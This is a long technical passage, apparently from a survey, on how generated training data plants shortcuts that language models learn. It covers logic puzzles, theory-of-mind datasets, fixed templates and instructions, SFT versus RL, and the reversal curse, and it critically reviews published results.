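Selecting difficult items can introduce a clue to the answer. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) compared two training sets of logic problems with equally long planned proofs. In one set, every proof needed nearly all the planned steps, while in the other a solver could skip most of them. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, at first seemed to learn more from the first set, scoring up to 11 points higher on an outside test. But proofs without shortcuts more often ended in a negated statement that contradicted the premises, so selecting them had strengthened the link between negation and the answer "contradiction". Once the researchers balanced negation in both sets, they found no reliable difference over 14 training runs.

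They also found strong clues in published datasets. In ProofWriter, RuleTaker's successor, checking only for negation separates contradicted from proved statements with 94.5% accuracy. Another dataset contains stories in which people put objects into boxes, remove them and move them around, with questions about what a box contains. In its basic version, the last sentence to mention an object always gives its location, so a model never has to combine two steps, however long the story is.

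### Training on one step at a time

BERT had to answer "true" or "false" directly from the puzzle, so it could use anything that predicted the answer. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, tested whether training on proofs would prevent this. They repeated the BERT experiment, with similar results, and then trained BART, a network of similar size that can write text, in two ways.

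One version wrote a whole proof followed by the answer, and the other wrote only the next rule to apply. A conventional program then checked that the rule's conditions held, added its conclusion to the facts and returned the updated puzzle to the network. This repeated until the network output true or false as the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on Rule-Priority puzzles.

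| Training | Rule-Priority, all depths | Label-Priority, all depths | Label-Priority, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, answer only | 98.5 | 84.7 | 50.0 |
| BART, whole proof | 84.5 | 75.2 | 63.4 |
| BART, one step at a time | 99.99 | 99.99 | 100 |

The one-step version scored above 99.8% overall on every combination of training and test data, so it had avoided the known shortcuts almost completely. A likely reason is that the number of rules helps a model guess the final answer but not choose the next rule. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why learning by steps can also extend to longer problems. If each step depends on only a little of the preceding text, short examples can contain every step that longer problems need. The theory fits SimpleLogic only loosely, since choosing a rule may require searching the whole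 puzzle.

The whole-proof version still relied on the shortcuts. After training on Label-Priority puzzles, it scored 76.5% on Rule-Priority puzzles of depth 6, but about 76% of those puzzles had the answer "false", and it got only 3% of the true ones right. It had learned that the answer to a deep question is usually "false". The same imbalance may explain why BERT's accuracy in the fourth row of the SimpleLogic results rises again with depth.

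The comparison doesn't prove that the one-step version did better because its training targets were shorter. It also had an outside program to keep track of the proof, and far more training examples, because the researchers had cut the puzzles into nearly four million steps. The whole-proof version did poorly even in distribution, so it may have had trouble learning to write the proofs at all. The program's checks mattered little, though, because in at most 0.02% of proofs the network proposed a rule whose conditions didn't hold.

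Some of the remaining mistakes came from the words used to fill the templates. BART had learned the ordinary meanings of these words before fine-tuning, and it sometimes wrote "courageous" for "fearless", or proved that someone was adorable when the question was whether they were cute.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

A researcher who plants a shortcut knows what it is, so they can measure how much a model relies on it. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with three artificial tasks in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*. In one, the model decides whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. In training, 70% of the items followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule.

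Averaged over the tasks, ordinary fine-tuning scored 68.8% on items where the researchers say the shortcut gives the right answer and 19.4% on items where it gives the wrong one. On the addition task, the model scored only 3.2% on the second group, so it had adopted the shortcut almost completely. It should then have scored close to 100% on the first group, but it scored 77.6%. The shortcut would score about the same (75%) on random pairs of digits, so the first group may have included items where the shortcut fails.

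If the 70% figure means that the shortcut determined the labels, as the description suggests, many training answers in this set-up were wrong by the true rule, whereas every label in SimpleLogic was correct. A model that learned the shortcut would then have been fitting most of its training data.

Cao and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing the change each training item would make to the network with the change that would improve its answers on a separate validation set. If the two changes differed in direction, or the item mainly taught the final answer, they gave the item less weight and removed part of its effect. Accuracy rose to 92.5% on the first group of items and 87.9% on the second. The method needs a validation set free of the shortcut. Theirs had 500 items, alongside 2,000 for training, and they don't report what accuracy ordinary fine-tuning on those 500 would have reached.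 They tested the method only on a tiny network of 3.2 million parameters.

### Stories about what people believe

Generators also leave unintended clues in data. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined eight datasets for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In the stories in one of them, Hi-ToM, people enter and leave rooms while objects move about. A hard question might be "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?"

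The researchers became suspicious when a model trained on Hi-ToM did better on questions with three or four levels of belief than on those with one or two. They found that they could correctly answer about 95% of all the questions, and 99% of the hardest, by giving the object's location when the first person named in the question left, regardless of who else the question named.

Zhong and colleagues looked for such rules systematically by asking a language model to propose shortcuts, turning each into a program and running it on separate items. They counted a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 points. They also measured how well simple features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the right choice. Four of the eight datasets failed the audit.

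They then trained models on ExploreToM, one of the four. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 49.5% to over 93% on new ExploreToM questions, but fell from 38.5% to below 33% on Hi-ToM. The researchers take this as evidence that data with shortcuts harm generalisation. However, Hi-ToM also has a strong shortcut, so the drop might partly mean that the model used that shortcut less often.

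Their other comparison avoids this difficulty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenToM and tested it on ToMATO, both of which had passed the audit. When they let the model write out its reasoning and rewarded it for correct answers, its score rose from 67.5% to 70.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 56.8%. Training on data that had passed the audit evidently did not ensure generalisation.

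Shortcuts can also mislead researchers who are choosing a training method. The method with written reasoning came last of three on ExploreToM, with 94.3% against 95.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but first on OpenToM, with 89.1% against 83.1%.

### Current models on rule puzzles

BERT's scores are a poor guide to how well today's models solve rule puzzles. Recent tests are a better guide, but they use models as released, so they don't show whether those models would learn the same clues if fine-tuned on SimpleLogic.

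Juran and colleagues generated 600 puzzles in plain English in which every proof must include a known number of steps. The model had to say whether a statement followed from the text, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for statements that followed from the text or contradicted it.

| Steps that every proof needs | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
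| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |

All the puzzles were evidently solvable as written. When gpt-oss-120b failed, it typically answered "neither" and wrongly reported that a premise was missing from the text. On puzzles where "neither" was correct, the models scored 97 to 99%.

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) use much larger puzzles, written in the programming language Prolog. For each text, their generator produces one question that has a proof and one that doesn't because of a single altered fact, so a model can't work out the answer by counting rules and facts. They tested eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026.

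All eight models scored close to 100% on shallow puzzles, but most were near the chance level of 50% beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 came second and was near chance at depth 22. Depth counts the levels of a branching proof, and every rule in the text is necessary, so a typical proof uses 95 rules at depth 10 and 1,820 at depth 20. At depth 6, the deepest level in SimpleLogic, four open-weight models averaged 89.5% without any fine-tuning, and one of them has only 4 billion parameters.

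Finding the right line in a long text was part of the difficulty. On questions that only required looking up a fact, the same four models averaged 99% when the text was very short but 85.5% when it had about 2,600 tokens. The researchers also limited most models to 64,000 output tokens, but this probably made little difference to the leading models, which used fewer than 20,000 on average.

Like gpt-oss-120b, several of these models increasingly defaulted to the answer "unprovable". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer for 97 of the 100 questions that had a proof and 91 of the 100 that didn't. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" for 84 of the same 100 unprovable questions, but identified the missing fact in only 34 of those 84.

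## Wording that stays fixed during fine-tuning

Wording that the generator never varies can cause problems even when the dataset's answers are balanced. If every topic has its own sentence form, a model can use the form to choose its answers. A model can also ignore an instruction that begins every item and still answer correctly. An in-distribution test doesn't reveal either problem because it repeats the same wording.

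### One sentence form per topic

A generator might write every statement about colour in the form "The cup is red" and every statement about material in the form "There is a cup made of wood". A model trained on these statements may then predict a colour from the first form and a material from the second, whatever else the sentence contains.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a dataset with this flaw. They took facts from Wikipedia, each linking two names by one of 17 relations, such as a place and its country or a person and their occupation. Each relation had its own grammatical template, a fixed sequence of word classes (verb, adverb, participle and so on). The researchers wrote two wordings by hand and generated the rest with the language model Claude Sonnet, then checked and corrected them. The wordings express only that the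 two names are connected, because a phrase like "is located in" would have given away the topic.

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 of these examples. In the test, the model had to supply the second name. They used five versions of each template, first with the relation it had been paired with in training and then with another. For example, a sentence about Paris and France might use the template that had always been paired with genres. The table gives the share of correct answers for the 13-billion-parameter model, with the "country" template as an illustration.

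| Version | Example | Own relation's template | Another relation's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | 0.13 | 0.24 |
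| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Only the paraphrase changes the grammatical structure. The other versions keep the sequence of word classes and replace the words.

With the exact wording, accuracy fell when the template came from another relation, by 0.51 for the smallest model, 0.41 for the middle one and 0.54 for the largest. The drop did not shrink consistently with size. Larger models did score higher on paraphrases of the relation's own template, with 0.53, 0.75 and 0.84 from smallest to largest.

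### What the antonym score shows

The model gave the expected name as often when the main words were replaced with antonyms as when they were replaced with synonyms, even though "France" is a poor way to complete a sentence denying that Paris has any connection with something. The model was apparently not using those words to judge whether the two names were connected. Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning.

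The published examples weaken that conclusion. To "lack a superficial detachment" from France is, if anything, to be attached to it, so a careful reader might also answer "France". Another antonym also reverses the meaning twice, by beginning with "Common ignorance suggests" and then saying that the two names rarely connect.

The disfluent sentences have the same sequence of word classes as the training sentences. By Shaib and colleagues' own criteria, a model that relies on syntax should score high on both the antonym and disfluent sentences, but the disfluent score was 0.13. The model may instead have recognised the small words. In the examples above, "is", "to", "a" and "with" occupy the same positions in the exact and antonym versions, while the disfluent version keeps only "to".

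The model probably learned several facts about each name and used the form of the sentence to choose among them. Memorised pairs alone can't explain the results, because a model that produced "France" whenever its input contained "Paris" would have scored highly with every version and every template. The model must still have learned the pairs, since the form of a sentence doesn't contain the word "France".

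All the templates in the dataset mean roughly that one name has something to do with another, so only the form indicates whether the answer should be a country, a continent or an occupation. In one published error, the 7-billion-parameter model received a sentence about Catalonia in the form trained for "instance of", which links a thing to its kind. It answered "province" where the researchers expected "Spain". That counts as a mistake, but the answer is reasonable because this form had meant "instance of" throughout training.

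The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use form to decide which fact to give, but not that form would override words that clearly name the relation. Testing that would require wordings such as "Paris lies in the country of" in a form that training had used only for a different relation.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same behaviour in models they had not fine-tuned, using templates from a public training collection. On a tweet sentiment task, accuracy with synonyms fell from 0.85 for familiar templates to 0.48 for unfamiliar ones in OLMo-2-7B, and from 0.69 to 0.36 in GPT-4o. However, they counted a template as familiar for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with the template's exact wording. A model that has failed with the exact wording will usually also score lower when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason for the failure.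 These drops are therefore much weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment. OLMo was also the only model that had definitely been trained on the collection.

A generator can avoid the problem by using several forms for each topic and the same forms across topics. Holding out a different form for each topic, as in the diagonal of object–colour pairs described earlier, would then show whether the model still depends on having seen a topic and a form together.

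### The same instruction every time

Researchers often fine-tune a model with a single fixed instruction. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the instruction changes after fine-tuning, and attributed the result to the training method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the answers in the dataset. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

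The main task was General Points, a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. The prompt set jacks, queens and kings to 10 in training, and to 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With an ace, a three, a king and a six, the training rule allows 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24, while the test rule requires a different solution, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. Every test hand had at least one face card, because the two rules are equivalent for hands without one, which make up about a third of random hands.

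In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to switch to "left" and "right". Both tasks had a text version and a version with pictures.

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with supervised fine-tuning, then continued from that same model with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each. The table gives the percentage of hands solved or, for navigation, the percentage of steps that were correct.

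| Out-of-distribution test | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black, pictures | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered every score, while reinforcement learning raised them all. But the gains on new card values were small and depended on how many attempts the model had at each hand. Reinforcement learning improved the text score by only 0.48 points with one attempt, compared with 5.99 with ten.

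The last row is closest to the colour datasets. The model trained on pictures of spades and clubs and was tested on hearts and diamonds. The instruction stayed the same and colour doesn't affect a card's value, but the shapes of the suits changed along with their colour. Supervised fine-tuning had trouble with pictures even in distribution, where none of the settings that Chu and colleagues tried gave an upward trend beyond 30%. The low score on red cards is therefore weak evidence that the model had memorised black ones. Chu and colleagues suggest that it concentrated on the arithmetic in the training answers and neglected the few tokens that identify the cards.

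The tests with new card values also changed the rule and the range of numbers at once. The test rule required the model to calculate with numbers above 10, which did not appear in training, so it could fail either by ignoring the rule or by following it and getting the arithmetic wrong.

In the published example of a test prompt, the task description gives the new values, but the description of the output format still gives face cards a value of 10. This may be an error only in the example. If the actual prompts were the same, a model that used 10 would have been following part of its instructions.

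Both models also began with supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison didn't test reinforcement learning on its own. Reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the original model, because the model's long, unstructured replies earned no useful rewards. It also failed to fix a model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

Chu and colleagues tested whether the training data, rather than the method, caused the drop in accuracy on the new rule. They repeated supervised fine-tuning on more varied examples that included mistakes and feedback, but accuracy still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of supervised fine-tuning. However, the added variety was in the attempts at solving hands. The examples apparently all used the same face-card rule, so the model could still fit them without reading the rule.

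### Right moves under the wrong names

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility directly in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks, General Points and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

In Sokoban, the training answers were always "up", "down", "left" or "right". The test prompts gave the four moves new names: the numbers 1 to 4, the letters A to D, or a mixture of symbols. The puzzles themselves were no harder. Let *s* be the state of the board, *g*(*s*) the correct direction, and *m* the list of names in the prompt. The intended rule is to answer

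*m*(*g*(*s*)).

If every training prompt contains the same list *m*₀, the rule *m*₀(*g*(*s*)), which ignores the prompt's list, gives exactly the same answers as the rule that uses it, so training can't distinguish between the two.

Lin and colleagues first measured whether replies were valid, separately from whether they succeeded. In Sokoban, a reply is valid if it uses one of the names in the prompt, even if the move is wrong. In General Points, a valid reply must apply the stated card values and form a legal equation. Validity was high early in training, then fell rapidly in most cases. The models could follow new instructions at first but lost this ability as fine-tuning continued.

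A low validity score doesn't show whether the model can still solve the puzzle. To find out, Lin and colleagues built "fake" environments, which present the new instruction but score answers by the old one. For example, the prompt might ask for a number from 1 to 4 while the program accepts only "up", "down", "left" and "right". A model that follows the new instruction should fail, and one that ignores it should do as well as in training.

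The models trained on fixed names did almost as well as they had in training. Lin and colleagues then varied the names by drawing four random words for each training item and listing their meanings in the prompt. The table shows success rates in Sokoban when the training data contained only final answers.

| Model and training | Trained-style test | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
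| Qwen, fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Llama, fixed names | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |

The models trained with fixed names scored zero because they output the old names for moves, not because they had memorised whole puzzles. They could still find the right moves. Varying the names fixed this but slightly reduced performance on the original task. It didn't consistently improve results on harder puzzles. On a larger board with two boxes, Qwen's success rate fell from 0.19 to 0.09, while Llama's rose from 0.08 to 0.12.

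### Card values and unfamiliar numbers

For General Points, Lin and colleagues trained on several sets of face-card values, such as 8 for all three cards, or 7, 8 and 9. They tested the models with values of 5 and 7 as well as with Chu and colleagues' 11, 12 and 13. In another test, the rule stayed the same but each hand contained a number from 14 to 19.

Lin and colleagues also compared training on final answers with training on written reasoning that leads to the answer. They began reinforcement learning after a short period of supervised fine-tuning on such reasoning. The table gives success rates.

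| Model and training | Trained-style test | All worth 5 | All worth 7 | Worth 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed rule, answers only | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, varied rules, answers only | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, fixed rule, with reasoning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, varied rules, with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
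| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Llama, fixed rule, answers only | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Llama, varied rules, answers only | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama, fixed rule, with reasoning | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama, varied rules, with reasoning | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

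Varying the rule in training was very effective when the new values were 5 or 7. The 7 is a slightly easier test because the jack had already been worth 7 in some training items, but the results for 5 were nearly as good.

Lin and colleagues' figures for 11, 12 and 13 don't support their claim that varied instructions resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. On that test, the one Chu and colleagues used, varying the instructions raised Llama's score only from 0 to 0.06 and Qwen's from 0.06 to 0.07. Models trained on answers alone also failed when the rule stayed the same and the numbers were larger, so reading the rule correctly would not have been enough. Adding written reasoning fixed this failure. Chu and colleagues' test combined an unread instruction with unfamiliar arithmetic, and the two problems needed different remedies.

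Reasoning was nearly enough by itself to restore attention to the instruction in General Points, perhaps because solving a hand in writing usually starts with listing the card values. It was not enough in Sokoban, where Llama trained with reasoning and fixed names scored only 0.21 to 0.43 with new names and still scored 0.32 in the fake environment. Adding varied names raised its scores to at least 0.95.

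The frozen instruction also doesn't explain every failure. Qwen trained on answers alone scored 0.01 in the fake version of General Points, compared with 0.61 on the original task. Unlike the other three combinations of model and task, this one had not simply kept using the old rule.

Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can match or surpass reinforcement learning. This result depends on the source of the reasoning examples, which were correct solutions from a separate model, Qwen3-8B, already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. Supervised fine-tuning was therefore imitating a model that had learned through reinforcement learning. The Sokoban comparison was also uneven for Llama, whose reinforcement-learning version scored only 0.43 on the test in the style it was trained on. For each method, the researchers reported the checkpoint (a saved version of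 the model) with the best average on the tests themselves, which tends to inflate scores. They tested only two tasks and two models, and recommend repeating the work more widely.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning also used a fixed instruction, yet its scores on new instructions rose. Earlier studies had found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, so it may leave more of the original ability to follow instructions intact. Lin and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning:

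α‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here θ stands for the model's current parameters, θ₀ for their original values, and α for the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the parameters move further from their original values.

With a strong penalty, Llama's success in Sokoban with new names rose from 0 to between 0.48 and 0.67, and its score in the fake environment fell from 0.83 to 0. But its success with the familiar names fell from 0.92 to 0.77. In General Points, even a weak penalty lowered the score on the original task from 0.71 to 0.56 and raised success with values of 5 to only 0.17. Varying the instruction worked better because it made the instruction useful during training, while the penalty only slowed the loss of a skill that the data didn't help maintain.

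Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) used it to train small models on text games with a single prompt format. In a game about household tasks, two Flan-T5 models reached success rates above 90% with that format, up from at most 45% before training. Success fell markedly when the same information was reordered, placed between tags or written as ordinary prose. The models are now very old, but the result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always generalise to new prompts.

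More recent comparisons also attribute much of the difference to the data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that scores outside the training subject often fall early in supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning and recover later, so a short experiment can make the method look worse than it is. They trained models on solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like General Points. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 53.0%, and its score on programming tasks rose from 37.5% to 43.8%. But better reasoning on new subjects evidently doesn't guarantee better use of new instructions, since the model's score on a test of following instructions fell from 64.2% to 61.3%, and the other two models trained on Countdown also did worse on that test.

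Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning often receive different amounts of data. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced eight solutions to each mathematics problem, while supervised fine-tuning at first used one. When both used about 138,000 solutions, including wrong ones, supervised fine-tuning did about as well on tasks outside mathematics. It did better still when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Like Lin and colleagues' reasoning examples, this mixture required reinforcement learning to be done first. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), also suggests that supervised fine-tuning may generalise poorly because of unfavourable training conditions rather than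 an inherent limit of the method.

### Rewording an instruction and changing it

Varied instructions work as a remedy only if the variation affects the answer. Suppose the cup dataset always begins with "Reply yes if the colours match, otherwise no." A researcher could reword this in a hundred ways, and a model that ignored all of them would still get every item right. Changing what the instruction requires has a different effect:

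| Test instruction | Model that follows it | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| If the two colours are the same, answer yes; if not, answer no. | right | right |
| Reply A if the colours match, otherwise B. | right | gives no valid answer |
| Reply no if the colours match, otherwise yes. | right | always wrong |

The last instruction is especially useful because a model that guesses would score about 50%, while one that follows the old rule would score zero. Marking the same replies by the old rule also shows whether the model can still compare the colours.

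The generator can also use this reversal in training. If "yes" means a match in a random half of the items and a mismatch in the other half, the statement and question alone no longer predict the answer, so the partial-input baseline without the instruction is 50%. A model could still memorise these two instructions, so the test should include another, such as the one with A and B.

*PAFT* (2025) varies the wording by generating a large set of prompts for the same task and switching to another every few training steps. This should make a model less dependent on any particular phrasing, as paraphrases do elsewhere in training data. But when all the prompts require the same answers, the model can learn to give those answers without using the prompts.

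Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction per model. Choi then tested each model's robustness with ten other wordings, scoring how well it ranked passages on a scale from 0 to 1. Instruction sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ten scores, so it is zero if the wording makes no difference.

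Before fine-tuning, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored between 0.20 and 0.48 depending on the wording. The table shows sensitivity to wording before and after training with either a short instruction or a detailed one that defined relevance.

| Model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
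| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning on a single instruction clearly reduced sensitivity in the two smaller models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, neither training instruction changed sensitivity by a statistically significant amount, but their effects differed significantly from each other. After training with the detailed instruction, this model's average score rose, but its score fell slightly on one of the shortest test wordings ("Does the passage answer the query?", followed by the two permitted labels).

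A third instruction, also more explicit than the short one, gave almost the same contrast. Length and the strictness of the definition changed together, so we can't tell which was responsible. Gemma-2-9B showed a similar but statistically uncertain difference, and Mistral-7B showed no difference.

These results don't necessarily contradict the finding by Lin and colleagues that a fixed instruction made models worse at following new ones. Choi's ten instructions all call for the same judgement with the same two labels, so a model that ignored them would have a sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. The lower figures could mean that the models understood the instructions better or that they depended on them less, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. An eleventh instruction that swapped the labels would have done so. The Vietnamese paraphrasing study described earlier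 was less vulnerable to this problem because its instructions called for either a small or a large change, and a model that ignored them could not have made both.

The result can also depend on how the model's answer is obtained. On a second task, about products, fine-tuning appeared to raise the 8-billion-parameter model's sensitivity from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171 when the model wrote its answer. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. Badly formatted replies can't explain the difference, since 99.8% of the written answers were valid.

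The choice of a fixed instruction can also have effects that would not show up in any test on the same task. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one task, then on a second with either the original instruction or one of 20 paraphrases. They tested it on both tasks and on others it had not been trained on. The paraphrases made almost no difference to performance on the second task but a large difference to performance on the first task and the untrained ones.

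In one experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, the second task was to summarise product reviews. When the instruction was "Create a concise summary based on the provided Amazon product review", performance on the earlier task was 65% lower than with the original wording. With a clumsier paraphrase that began "Using Amazon's products reviews provided", it was 91% higher. Performance on an untrained task was 55% lower with the first paraphrase and 52% higher with the second. These are relative changes, so they may look large if the original scores were low.

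Paraphrases that preserved performance on the earlier task usually helped with untrained tasks too. Shi and colleagues found that the model tended to give the training answers a higher probability before fine-tuning under the better paraphrases. They therefore recommend measuring this probability for several wordings and training with the one that gives the highest. For a template dataset, the measurement requires no extra training, but the test after fine-tuning has to include tasks from outside the generator.

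## Whether a trained statement supports new inferences

In most of the tests so far, the prompt contained the statement the model needed. For example, "The cup is red" came just before "Is the cup red?", and fine-tuning only had to teach the model how to use the statement. A stricter test puts the statement in the training data and leaves it out of the prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gets a question whose answer follows from the statement, so it has to retrieve the fact from its parameters and draw the inference.

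### Rephrasing, reversal and deduction

The facts have to be new to the model, so researchers usually invent them. One dataset uses "gruds", "abmes" and "rony" to stand for "dogs", "mammals" and "warm-blooded". Training data using these words might state that gruds are a type of abmes and that abmes are rony.

| Test | Statement the model should accept | With real words |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Every grud is a kind of abme. | Every dog is a kind of mammal. |
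| Reversal | Abmes include gruds. | Mammals include dogs. |
| Two-step deduction | Gruds are rony. | Dogs are warm-blooded. |

A model that fails the rephrasing test may never have stored the fact, so its failures on the other two tests would be weak evidence about whether it can draw inferences.

A reversal also has to be valid. "All dogs are mammals" doesn't imply that all mammals are dogs, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that exchanging the two terms can produce a test whose expected answer is wrong. The cup sentences are hard to reverse for another reason, which is that "What is red?" has several correct answers if several objects are red. Researchers therefore use comparisons ("taller" becomes "shorter") or pair each name with a description that fits nobody else.

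### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The statements always put the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30. Statements about a third group appeared in both orders, to give the model examples of such facts being reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order in which it appeared.

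When the question followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. The description score is lower partly because descriptions are harder to reproduce exactly. When the question reversed the order, the scores were 0.0% and 0.1%. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, and this held in all 12 training runs across four model sizes. A larger dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help. But when the statement was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed nearly all the facts.

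Training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after reading A, which raises *p*(B | A). The reversed question depends on *p*(A | B). Bayes' theorem connects the two,

*p*(A | B) = *p*(B | A) × *p*(A) / *p*(B),

but nothing in ordinary training makes a network's separate predictions obey it. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but later experiments with newer models have repeated the basic result.

### The same facts in training and in the prompt

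Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two conditions systematically. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then asked the same questions. Besides the celebrity data, they built three datasets from invented words:

- **Comparisons.** There were 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in 10 training examples with different preambles ("Did you know that"). The test asked whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
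- **Syllogisms.** Each of the 69 training examples gave two premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model then had to prefer "All troff are yomp" to five other statements about troff and yomp.
- **Connected knowledge.** This dataset copied the structure of real knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations. The researchers replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles of 4 to 20 sentences.

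For the connected knowledge, each wrong option was true of something else in the dataset. If the right answer was that gruds are rony, a wrong option might say that they are zept, a property that telks have. A model therefore couldn't choose correctly just by recognising a familiar phrase.

The prompt condition is a useful control because a fine-tuned model can fail for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. The question may be unclear, the invented words may cause errors, or the model may not treat "less dangerous" as the reverse of "more dangerous". If the model answers correctly when the facts are in the prompt, these explanations are unlikely. The remaining explanations are how fine-tuning stored the fact and how the model retrieves it.

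| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | near zero | nearly perfect |
| Comparisons, reversed | lower | somewhat higher |
| Syllogisms | above chance | much higher |
| Connected knowledge, rephrased | lower | somewhat higher |
| Connected knowledge, reversed | above chance | much higher |
| Connected knowledge, deductions | lower | much higher |
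| Connected knowledge, held-out categories | low | barely higher |

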